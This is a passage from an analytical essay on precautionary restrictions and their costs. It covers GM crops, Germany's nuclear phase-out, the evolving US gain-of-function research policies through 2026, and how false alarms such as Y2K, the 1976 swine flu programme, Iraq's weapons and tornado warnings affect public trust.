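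The Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for commercial planting, in 2021. In April 2024 its Court of Appeals stopped the planting, after farmers and campaigners argued that nobody had shown the rice was safe. The order was to last until government agencies proved the rice's safety and met all legal requirements. This requirement resembles the demand that seven European governments made in 1999, and the order did not specify how much proof would be enough.

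Officials contested the ruling. In October 2026, supporters of GM crops were still worried about the courts. ISAAA, which promotes these crops, and an industry association organised a two-day event on legal challenges, described in ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). Breeding problems can explain the delay before 2021, but not a court order against a rice that regulators had approved. The order probably does less damage than a similar one would in India, because fewer Filipino children now lack vitamin A.

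### Zambia's refusal of food aid

In 2002, during a severe food shortage in southern Africa, Zambia rejected American food aid because it contained GM maize. The government said it was worried about people's health, and it also feared that farmers would plant some of the grain and that European buyers would then reject Zambian produce. Several neighbouring countries accepted the maize once it had been milled, which prevented it from being planted, but Zambia refused milled maize too.

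The United States told the WTO panel that Europe's halt had contributed to restrictions on GM products in some developing countries, according to UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. The United States was suing the EU and wanted to export GM crops, so its claim alone doesn't establish the link. Fear of losing exports is a plausible link because it depended on how Europeans would treat GM grain, but Zambia's government could have formed its view on health independently of Europe. Aid agencies also brought in other food, so the number of people who went hungry doesn't show how many the refusal harmed.

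Even so, the case complicates the argument that people shouldn't have to bear risks from which they gain nothing. European shoppers had plenty of other food and gave up little by avoiding GM products. If their caution influenced Zambia, most of the harm fell on much poorer people who had no say in European policy.

### Nuclear power and other technologies held back

Estimates of this kind are more reliable when people give up something they already use. Germany began closing its nuclear plants faster after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha compared what German power stations did with what they would probably have done if the reactors had kept running. They found that coal replaced much of the lost power and deaths from the extra air pollution made up most of the cost to society. They judged this cost far larger than the savings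 from a lower risk of accidents and less nuclear waste.

The reactors were already running and researchers had long studied the effects of coal smoke, so the German estimate doesn't depend on a guess about when a product would have been ready. But Germany was withdrawing from a mature technology and could have known most of the harm in advance, so the estimate is of little use for judging early action. The case supports Sunstein's warning that a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal.

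AI Impacts did case studies of three technologies that people have held back for decades in some places: nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials. Korzekwa concludes from them that social attitudes strongly influence whether anyone pursues a technology, especially when enforceable rules back those attitudes. Attitudes are often local, so building a reactor is far more acceptable in France than in Italy. Memorable accidents and scandals also affect them for a long time. Opponents of challenge trials still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left black men with syphilis untreated.

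Informal restrictions can end suddenly if the right person breaks them, but no single scientist could have changed the EU's GM law that way. Climate scientists mostly avoided geoengineering until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, published a paper on cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

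Korzekwa's main doubt about the cases is that it isn't clear who would have profited from going ahead. Society might have gained billions from earlier vaccines or more reactors, but no company could have collected most of that money, so perhaps nobody was strongly tempted. Golden Rice fits this pattern, because its developers were offering it free to people who had little money or influence. Europe's livestock farmers, by contrast, needed cheap feed, and the EU kept approving GM imports for them while its members banned planting similar crops at home. Restrictions seem to last longest when the people they harm are poor, scattered or unaware of the loss, so a harmful mistake may not correct itself.

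## Gain-of-function research and the problem of scope

The EU's law on GM crops sorted plants by how breeders had made them, so it treated many harmless changes like risky ones. American officials have had similar trouble with experiments on pathogens, where the worst case is a pandemic. Since 2012 they have tried at least five times to separate dangerous experiments from ordinary microbiology. The early rules did not cover some work that worried many scientists. The latest rules, which the White House released on 28 July 2026, could apply to a study of almost any microbe.

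### Why the dangerous part is hard to define

The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) defines gain of function, in the broad sense, as any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. Such mutations often occur in nature, and scientists also cause them on purpose. According to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, researchers use the altered microbes to design vaccines, prepare for outbreaks and predict how viruses will evolve.

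Much routine work fits this description. Flu vaccine makers use viruses that grow well in hens' eggs. Researchers who want to test a vaccine in mice may first have to adapt the virus so that it infects mice. To learn whether bacteria can become resistant to a new antibiotic, researchers expose them to the drug and see which survive. The microbe gains a function each time, but it doesn't necessarily become more dangerous to people.

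The experiments that people fear use many of the same methods as other experiments and differ mainly in their results, which often nobody knows in advance. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University, points out that this uncertainty is the reason for doing an experiment at all.

Each way of defining which research to restrict has a weakness. A list of pathogens is easy to follow, but it can't include a virus that nobody has discovered. A list of forbidden changes restricts work on harmless microbes as well as deadly ones. A rule based on the expected result addresses the real danger, but somebody has to guess the result.

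### Bird flu in ferrets and the first two pauses

In 2011 two teams, one led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, announced that they had each made a version of the bird flu virus H5N1 that could pass between mammals. They worked with ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed a large share of the people known to have caught it but had hardly ever spread from one person to another, and the experiments suggested that it could acquire this ability. Supporters thought the results would help scientists recognise a dangerous strain in the wild. Opponents feared an accident, or that someone would use the published methods as a recipe.

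Flu researchers voluntarily stopped this work in January 2012. They meant the halt to be brief, but it lasted about a year. Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, reports that it ended the month before the government released new rules in February 2013. As in the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, the people who stopped were the ones who wanted to do the experiments. The scope of the 2012 halt caused little trouble because it covered one kind of experiment on one virus.

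The government began in March 2012 by telling agencies to review all the research they funded on a list of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, as Akst describes in *Risky Research Review*. The list included H5N1 but no coronaviruses, although the coronavirus that causes SARS had killed hundreds of people in 2003.

The government took a stricter measure in October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox that summer. It stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air among mammals. It also asked researchers who already had funding for such experiments to pause them voluntarily.

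The pause soon proved too broad in at least one area. MERS, another coronavirus, doesn't readily infect ordinary mice, so scientists were adapting it to mice to test vaccines and drugs. The pause covered this work. Officials could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security, and they used that power to let several projects continue, including work on MERS in mice.

During the pause, the government commissioned a study of the risks and benefits, and its biosecurity advisers held a long review. In 2016 the advisers concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. The finding was sensible, but officials still had to define that subset in words a grant reviewer could apply.

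In December 2017, US officials ended the pause on funding gain-of-function research and began reviewing projects individually. A project needed the new review if researchers expected it to create, transfer or use an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen", meaning one likely to spread widely among people and make them seriously ill. Few projects ever entered the review, either because very little dangerous research was going on or because the definition failed to cover it.

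The government's own advisers came to favour the second explanation. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB, 2023) warned that the definition could overlook some research on pathogens with enhanced potential to cause a pandemic. The board wanted reviewers to judge what a modification might produce, whatever method the scientists used. It found the review process generally appropriate, and its main complaint was about which projects were sent for review. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* also identified substantial gaps in the American rules.

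### How COVID-19 changed the argument

Before 2020, the debate over gain-of-function research took place mainly within science and biosecurity. The pandemic made it a party-political issue. The NIH had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the Chinese city where doctors identified the first outbreak, and politicians fought over whether that research counted as gain of function. The Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* reports that many intelligence agencies and President Donald Trump have concluded that a laboratory accident was the likely source of the pandemic, but it calls the evidence far from conclusive. Others think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals.

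This dispute affects whether restricting the research counts as early action. If an altered virus escaped from a laboratory in 2019, the harm is no longer speculative, and every restriction since then has come too late. If the virus came from an animal, restrictions on altering viruses are still precautions against something that hasn't happened. Even proof of a laboratory accident wouldn't settle the question of scope, because researchers also collect viruses from bats and store them unaltered, and a rule about enhancing pathogens wouldn't stop one of those from escaping.

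Political support for restricting the research has shifted. Trump's first administration ended the funding pause in 2017, and his second banned some of the research outright. On 29 July 2026, the day after the ban's release, a Republican-led Senate committee questioned Anthony Fauci, who had run the NIH's infectious disease institute during the pandemic. AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026) reports that he declined to answer dozens of questions. In an analysis introduced by Patnaik in *Beyond Fauci* (2026), Nishant Sirohi argues that such political theatre is bad for biosecurity while oversight remains national and fragmented. That may be true, but people who support a restriction for partisan reasons can still be right about the danger.

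The two scientific camps briefly came close to agreeing. In May 2024 the White House released rules prompted by the pandemic and by concern about the Wuhan studies. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that the rules would send more experiments to special review but were narrower than an earlier proposal. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, they also dropped the term "gain of function" as too vague and referred instead to "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential".

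Zimmer and Mueller (2024) asked people on both sides of the debate about the new policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for tighter control, gave it an A minus and called it much clearer than the old guidance, but complained that the government would tell the public too little about the research it reviewed. Gronvall, who worried about impeding useful work, was also largely positive but said success would depend on how health officials interpreted the rules. The officials had a year to prepare before the policy took effect.

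### The order of May 2025 and the suspended projects

Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, directing agencies to revise or replace the 2024 policy just as institutions were due to start following it. According to Stanford's *Dual Use Research of Concern*, the order defined "dangerous gain-of-function research" as work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more able to cause disease or easier to transmit. The research also had to be capable of causing "significant societal consequences" and to seek or achieve one of several listed outcomes.

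Several experts told *Science* that this wording was vague and could curtail pathogen studies with low risks and high benefits, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order.

On 18 June 2025, the NIH announced that it would end support for research that met the definition if it was conducted in certain foreign countries, and suspend all other such research at least until a new policy was in place. It then had to decide which of its thousands of projects met the definition.

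The NIH suspended 40 projects, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news report in *Science*. About half involved tuberculosis. Scientists don't usually expect the tuberculosis bacterium to cause a dangerous new outbreak, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. Other projects studied the antibodies people make against deadly viruses, without using the viruses directly. The NIH has since halted at least a few more.

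Some of the tuberculosis work may have deserved a closer look. Drug-resistant tuberculosis is a serious disease, and biosecurity rules have long covered making germs resistant to treatment. But a restriction meant to prevent pandemics should not have started there. Restricting the antibody studies is harder to defend, since a scientist who never handles the virus can hardly make it more dangerous.

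The suspension was supposed to be short, but by September 2025 the order's deadlines had passed with no new policy. Reason (2025) found critics of gain-of-function research as frustrated as the scientists. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised the NIH on the new rules, called the delay very disappointing. Reason also reported signs that the NIH was still funding risky virology. A vague definition can therefore stop a safe project while allowing a dangerous one to go ahead.

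### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The new policy came about ten months later. The NIH's director, Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The text, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for work on a biological agent, such as a microbe or toxin, if the work aims at any of seven outcomes, brings one about, or carries a "substantial risk" of doing so:

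1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from molecules that are mirror images of those in natural life
2. disrupting immunity to the agent, or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
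6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, trade losses for an important farm product, or the release of hazardous information.

Research that "could potentially result in" one of these outcomes, and could have such consequences, counts as potential dangerous gain-of-function research. An agency may fund it, but only after a review:

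1. The lead researcher assesses every proposal against the definitions and attests to the result in writing.
2. If the work might qualify, the researcher and a committee at the institution, with at least five expert members, analyse its risks and benefits. If an agency wants to fund it, they complete a fuller assessment and a plan for avoiding the prohibited outcomes.
3. A single independent board for the whole government makes a recommendation to the agency, normally within 90 days. An emergency review should take no more than 30.
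4. If the agency funds the project, the institution checks it at least once a year. If the research may have crossed the line, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

Researchers or institutions that break these rules can lose their current federal funding and be barred from new life sciences funding for up to five years. The penalties can apply even to a researcher who fails to recognise that an experiment has unexpectedly become dangerous. Funding contracts must also tie compliance to the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, so a wrong attestation could lead to a lawsuit. Each year the board may audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work was not covered.

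The international restrictions are broader still. Agencies may not fund any life sciences research in a "country of concern", and the policy defines life sciences as all disciplines of biology. Read literally, this bars funding for a study of wheat genetics there as well as one of bat viruses. Most biology research can't start an outbreak, so the reason for such a wide ban must be national security more generally.

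The rules also have gaps. Institutions that receive federal money must report privately funded experiments that meet the definitions, but the government says it would need new legislation to ban them. Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a foreign entity of concern, even if scientists use it to design new biological agents. The rules for dangerous gain-of-function research apply when someone proposes to build the design. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will set up a group to monitor the use of AI in biology.

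| Measure | What it covered | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy | 15 listed pathogens and toxins | Required review |
| 2014 pause | Certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Stopped new funding, with exemptions |
| 2017 framework | Enhanced pathogens likely to cause a severe pandemic | Required review before funding |
| 2024 policy | Listed agents, and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | Required review |
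| 2026 policy | Any biological agent, if one of seven outcomes and serious consequences are possible | Bans some work and requires review of the rest |

### An unclear boundary with high penalties

The seven outcomes are nearly the same as those in the 2012 policy. Officials used the earlier list to choose which research on 15 agents to review more closely. A broad description does little harm in that role, because at worst it causes an unnecessary review. Under the 2026 policy, the government applies the same descriptions to every agent and uses them to decide what to ban.

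The most important distinction is between dangerous research, which no agency may fund, and potentially dangerous research, which can go to review. Dangerous research carries a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, but the policy never defines "substantial risk". Potentially dangerous research is research that experts would expect to produce such an outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". Suppose they think an experiment has a 5% chance of making a flu virus more transmissible. That chance is not trivial, but one official could call it substantial and ban the experiment while another sent it for review. ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, rightly calls the distinction ambiguous.

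Some parts of the policy are hard to reconcile. Researchers whose work is potentially dangerous must submit a risk mitigation plan before an agency can fund it, yet under the policy's definition, the plan can't be used to allow such research. The policy gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance in one place and 120 in another. A footnote includes an instruction to weigh the benefits of research that leads to vaccines and treatments, but it doesn't explain whether a large enough benefit would take an experiment out of the banned category. These problems seem inconsistent with the claim by ASPR, the federal health preparedness office, in its summary that the policy replaces complex and subjective rules with "a single, clear standard".

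There is a reasonable case for the broad approach. A list would have missed the virus that caused COVID-19, since nobody knew it existed, and the 2017 framework shows that a narrow definition can leave reviewers with almost nothing to review. The new board also addresses an old complaint about scientific self-regulation, that the agency paying for research shouldn't judge its safety. If the board's members are sensible, they may read the requirement of serious consequences strictly and leave most of microbiology alone. Lipsitch, who wanted stricter rules, says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive".

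Lenient reviewers won't solve the whole problem, because the penalties also affect what researchers propose. A scientist who misjudges a borderline experiment could lose five years of funding. Many will drop such experiments rather than risk that, and the board will never hear of them. Gronvall goes further and thinks the policy is intended "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. According to the official summary, the policy isn't meant to impede basic or applied research. Its vague wording makes a chill likely whatever the intention was.

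Vaccine research is particularly likely to fall under the policy. To test whether a vaccine will still work against next year's virus, scientists may need to make a variant that partly escapes it, which is the second outcome on the list. Adapting a virus to mice changes its host range, which is the fifth outcome. The policy states that it doesn't prohibit the development of essential medical products, but a laboratory that adapts viruses to mice may be several years away from any product.

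Critics of gain-of-function research answer that society would lose little without it. In *New USG DURC policy*, the virologist Wain-Hobson reviews published papers on experiments that produce novel human viruses and argues that many of the experiments can't yield meaningful results. If so, banning them would sacrifice little, and even a slight chance of a pandemic would justify the ban. But this argument applies only to a small and alarming part of virology. It gives no reason to stop ordinary research, such as work on tuberculosis or antibodies, which is what most of the microbiologists' complaints are about.

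A restriction can pass the threshold rule and still fail Steel's test of efficiency. Suppose ten projects carry all the danger, stopping them prevents an expected harm of 100, and each stopped project is a loss of 2 to society. Stopping the ten means a loss of 20. If officials also stop 30 harmless projects, the loss rises to 80 and the harm prevented stays at 100. The restriction still passes the threshold rule, so its supporters can truthfully say that it does more good than harm. But it fails the efficiency test, because stopping only the ten dangerous projects would protect people just as well and avoid three-quarters of the loss.

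### Documented and predicted losses

The documented losses are mostly time. Flu researchers gave up about a year of certain H5N1 experiments, and the pause that began in October 2014 delayed some projects by up to three years. The 40 projects the NIH suspended in 2025 were still on hold in July 2026. The exemptions for MERS research show that officials thought part of the 2014 pause was a mistake.

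The larger losses are predictions. ASM expects the new policy to impede the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, 2026) reports a similar warning from infectious disease and biosafety experts. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect and treat disease. These predictions are plausible and come from people who know the work, but the policy also restricts what those people do. None of them has yet identified a vaccine or treatment that patients went without because of a pause, though such a loss would be hard to find even if it were real.

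The benefits of restriction are just as uncertain. Nobody can name an outbreak that the pauses prevented, but preventing even one could outweigh all the delays since 2012. That possibility is a good reason to restrict the ferret experiments and accept some lost research, but it is not a reason to restrict an antibody study that uses no virus.

The suspension has an exit criterion. The NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, promises to lift it once agencies have issued their guidance and the review board exists. Officials can meet this condition without settling any scientific question, which makes it much better than a demand for proof of safety. But scientists can't end the suspension sooner, whatever they learn about the risk. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November 2026,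 still showed the research as paused and told institutions to watch for guidance. By then 17 months had passed since the NIH's June 2025 notice, longer than the voluntary halt on H5N1 research had lasted. When the suspension ends, the tuberculosis projects will still have to go through the new review if officials think they might be dangerous.

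## What happens to trust when the harm does not come

The pauses in virus research may have prevented an outbreak, or there may never have been one to prevent. Most people see only that research was restricted and no harm followed, and they have to decide from that whether to believe the next warning. If they disbelieve it and the danger is real, officials may be unable to get them to act.

### How often warnings prove false

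In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner tried to find out how often regulators act against dangers that don't exist. They searched for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that someone had called false positives. Most came from a few works by critics of regulation, including one by Aaron Wildavsky. They then checked each case against reviews by international bodies or national agencies or, if there were none, against the journal literature.

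In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner list verdicts on 88 cases. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if officials had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk wasn't there. Four cases met both conditions.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
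| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution might create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

From 1977, the United States required a warning label on saccharin, a sweetener, because it gave rats bladder cancer. Scientists now generally agree that it doesn't do this to people. American regulators also held back food irradiation, which kills germs, long after reviewers had found the food safe to eat. The other two false positives were preparations for natural hazards. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture planned for extra corn because it expected a plant disease to devastate the crop again, and in 1976 the government tried to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu. So only two of the 88 cases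 are proven examples of the mistake that critics of early action worry about, which is restricting a safe product.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are rare and that fear of them is misplaced. Their review does show that critics' lists of needless scares are unreliable, since seven times as many of the listed dangers turned out to be real as false. But it can't show how often warnings in general prove false, because its 88 cases are ones critics complained about, not a sample of all warnings. It also leaves out mistakes nobody noticed, and forgone benefits are easy to miss.

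The result also depends heavily on how a false positive is defined. Of the 64 cases that the reviewers classed as real, unsettled or false, 6% are false positives if every unsettled danger turns out to be real, and 56% if none does. The reviewers classed genetically modified crops as unsettled, although large reviews have found no support for the claim that eating them damages health. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objects that the reviewers called some risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm, sometimes by treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as measurements. This criticism is serious because it concerns the largest group of settled cases.

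The review also covers regulation rather than credibility, so it leaves out alarms that can do harm without any official acting on them. The reviewers excluded the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism because no government restricted the vaccine. That claim came from a study of 12 children, and large studies contradicted it, but vaccination rates in Britain fell while parents believed it.

### The Year 2000 problem

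Even when officials were right to act, people may remember the episode as a false alarm. Many twentieth-century computer programs stored the year as two digits, so a program might read "00" as 1900. Engineers feared that computers in banks, power stations and hospitals would miscalculate dates or stop working on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars worldwide, roughly $100 billion of it in the United States, to find and repair the faulty code. The new year began with very little disruption, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax.

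The Y2K danger was real, as engineers could show by setting a computer's clock forward and watching the program fail. They found and fixed many faults this way, but they missed some. The Pentagon couldn't process information from some of its spy satellites for several hours, and a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results in a test for Down's syndrome.

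Critics have a better argument in the countries that did less about Y2K. Italy, Russia and South Korea started late and spent much less than the United States or Britain, and they came through almost as well. This is partly because some of them relied less on computers, and all of them could use repairs that software companies had already written for richer customers. But their experience also suggests that the most cautious countries spent too much. It made sense to test critical systems in advance, such as those in hospitals, and to fix many of the others only if they failed, since a shop can wait for a repair if its till prints the wrong year. This approach fits Wildavsky's argument for combining anticipation with resilience.

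People can accept that the Y2K threat was real and still think that much of the money was wasted. The quiet start to 2000 doesn't settle either point. To judge them, people would have to look at the test records and at the systems nobody repaired, and few members of the public ever will.

### Whether voters reward prevention

This difficulty also affects elected politicians. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared disaster spending with presidential election results in more than 3,000 American counties between 1988 and 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief money after a disaster but not for money spent on preparing for one. Yet each dollar spent on preparation prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run.

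One suggested explanation is that voters can't see what a flood would have done without the new defences, whereas a family that receives a relief cheque knows what it gained. Another is that the benefits of the defences may arrive years after the politician who funded them has left office.

Voters may still want prevention. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a survey of about 2,900 Americans in which 69% put prevention first and 20% put relief first. Majorities preferred prevention even among people who distrusted the government, and most of the support for prevention remained after people heard the arguments for relief. Surveys like this can overstate support, because respondents give up nothing by favouring prevention. But the paper also reports that ballot measures on disaster prevention, which have real consequences, pass as often as other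 measures.

Both findings can be true if voters approve of prevention but seldom hear about it. Gilens and colleagues think this is likely, since reporters cover a flood more than a flood wall. This explanation is more hopeful than short-sightedness, because politicians could address it by publicising what they have prevented. But they would have to persuade people that a disaster would otherwise have happened, and people who doubt the original warning won't believe that either.

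### The 1976 swine flu programme

Early in 1976, several soldiers fell ill with flu at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one died. Laboratories identified a new virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and blood tests suggested it had infected more than 200 recruits. Many experts believed that pandemics occurred roughly every 11 years and that one was nearly due. Vaccine had arrived too late for most people in the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, but this time manufacturers had several months to make it.

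In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. He later defended the gamble, saying, "I would rather be ahead of the curve than behind it." Health workers vaccinated more than 40 million people that autumn, but the virus did not spread beyond the base. Doctors then began reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. By mid-December, the government's Center for Disease Control (CDC) had received 107 reports, including six deaths. According to Hansen and Tickner, the syndrome affected one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people and fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. At those rates, a group of 40 million people would have 200 to 400 cases if vaccinated and fewer than 40 if not. Officials halted the programme on 16 December.

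David Sencer, who ran the CDC at the time, still defended the decision 30 years later. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) argues that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. The threshold rule gives this view some support. If 400 people developed the syndrome and the death rate matched the early reports, the vaccine killed about 22. The 1957 pandemic had killed about 70,000 Americans. If the programme could have halved the deaths in a similar pandemic, even a 1 in 1,000 chance of one would have justified the risk.

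That calculation compares vaccinating everyone with doing nothing, but one member of the CDC's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared. Sencer thought this would be too slow, which was a reasonable worry, since health workers needed ten weeks to vaccinate 45 million people. By October, though, about eight months had passed without any sign that the virus was spreading, so the case for waiting was much stronger. Sencer and Millar admit that a programme is harder to change or stop once a president has made it a personal initiative. The original decision was defensible, but officials should have reconsidered it in the autumn.

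The programme led to more than 4,100 lawsuits against the government, which paid out $83 million. A *New York Times* article called it a fiasco, and the incoming health secretary dismissed Sencer. Some of the public's suspicion had begun before anyone fell ill. The vaccine's manufacturers refused to release it until the government agreed to cover injury claims, and Sencer and Millar think this convinced people that something was wrong with it. Newspapers also reported the programme's cost as $1.9 billion, which was the total of a larger spending bill, when its budget was $137 million.

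The injuries, lawsuits and dismissal are well documented, but a lasting loss of trust in the government is only plausible. Sencer and Millar describe hostile press coverage but do not measure whether Americans were less willing to accept vaccines in later years. When a different swine flu virus caused a pandemic in 2009, opponents of vaccination brought up 1976, but some of them would have opposed the vaccine anyway.

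### The weapons that Iraq did not have

The political effects are easier to trace after the invasion of Iraq. The American and British governments justified going to war in March 2003 mainly by saying that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Inspectors searched the country afterwards and found no stockpiles. British inquiries that reported in 2004 and 2016 criticised how the government had used its intelligence. The intelligence reports had contained doubts and qualifications, but ministers had told the public that the threat was certain.

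In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The British government blamed the Syrian regime and asked the House of Commons to support military action in principle. The prime minister, David Cameron, acknowledged that the Iraq war had poisoned public opinion and that nobody could be completely certain who was responsible for the attack. The Commons rejected the motion by 285 votes to 272. President Barack Obama then decided to seek approval from Congress before ordering American strikes, and dropped the plan when Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons.

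Iraq wasn't the only reason members of Parliament voted no. Some doubted that strikes would achieve anything, some feared a wider war, and some thought Britain lacked the authority to act without the United Nations. But the motion would have passed if seven of the members who voted no had voted yes, so even a small loss of trust could have decided the vote.

This loss of trust may not have done harm. People who have been misled about one war have good reason to ask for better evidence before the next, and the strikes might have gone badly. But they may also discount a true warning. In early 2022 American and British officials said that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. Some journalists and European officials brought up Iraq in response, and the invasion began within weeks.

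### What tornado warnings show about fatigue

Tornado warnings are better evidence than a single war or vaccination programme, which can't show whether repeated false alarms make people stop listening. American forecasters issue a great many tornado warnings, and about three-quarters are false alarms.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared places where false alarms were more and less common, controlling for differences such as tornado strength and how much notice people had. Where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. However, Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning. In some places, the same conditions may also make tornadoes both deadlier and harder to forecast.

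*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports a telephone survey of 804 people, conducted within a month of a tornado or tornado warning in their area. Residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken any protective action. But the link was weak, and only about one in ten of the households called took part.

Nearly two-thirds of people in the survey rated the frequency of false alarms as 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although more than half of all warnings were false in most of the areas. People in counties with more false alarms didn't report noticing more of them once the researchers controlled for other factors. If residents don't know that their warnings are unreliable, it is hard to see how a loss of trust could explain their behaviour.

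Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four surveys of about 4,160 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual false alarm rate didn't predict whether people took protective action, and people who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. However, false alarm rates in these counties averaged about 87%, so the surveys included few people who were used to reliable warnings. They are better evidence that people can tolerate many false alarms than that false alarms make no difference.

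Forecasters can't reduce false alarms without making their warnings worse in other ways. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that by 2017 they had begun to demand stronger evidence before issuing a warning. They raised fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Lim and colleagues cite a study that found missed tornadoes also damage trust.

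How hard a warning is to obey probably affects how quickly people tire of it. A family can shelter from a tornado at home and come out soon afterwards. Leaving home for days is much harder, and *Behavioral Fatigue* describes many reports of people who refused to evacuate, and died, after several false alarms about hurricanes, wildfires or mudslides. The reports mostly cover particular disasters, so they don't show how common the problem is.

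The tornado studies are a weak basis for assuming that the public would forgive a mistaken pause on a technology as easily as a false tornado warning. A long restriction is more like an evacuation than sheltering in the basement for an hour, because it burdens people for as long as it lasts. Tornado warnings also prove right or wrong almost at once, and the same trusted agency issues all of them. Warnings about new technologies, including past alarms about AI, may stay unresolved for years and often come from people whose motives others question.

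### When candour protects credibility

Officials can't avoid all false alarms, but they can avoid claiming more certainty than they have. A scientist who says a volcano will erupt is wrong if it doesn't, whereas one who gives a 20% chance has told people that it will probably stay quiet. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that people lose faith in warnings fastest when they take each one as a yes-or-no prediction, and that being open about uncertainty can preserve trust. It suggests presenting alerts as levels of risk, as fire services do.

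The public seems willing to make this distinction. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that didn't happen, while 35% described a warning that nobody should have given. Forecasters could help people tell the two apart by explaining their mistakes, as PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) recommends. But the National Weather Service had no system for telling the public that a tornado warning had been false, or why.

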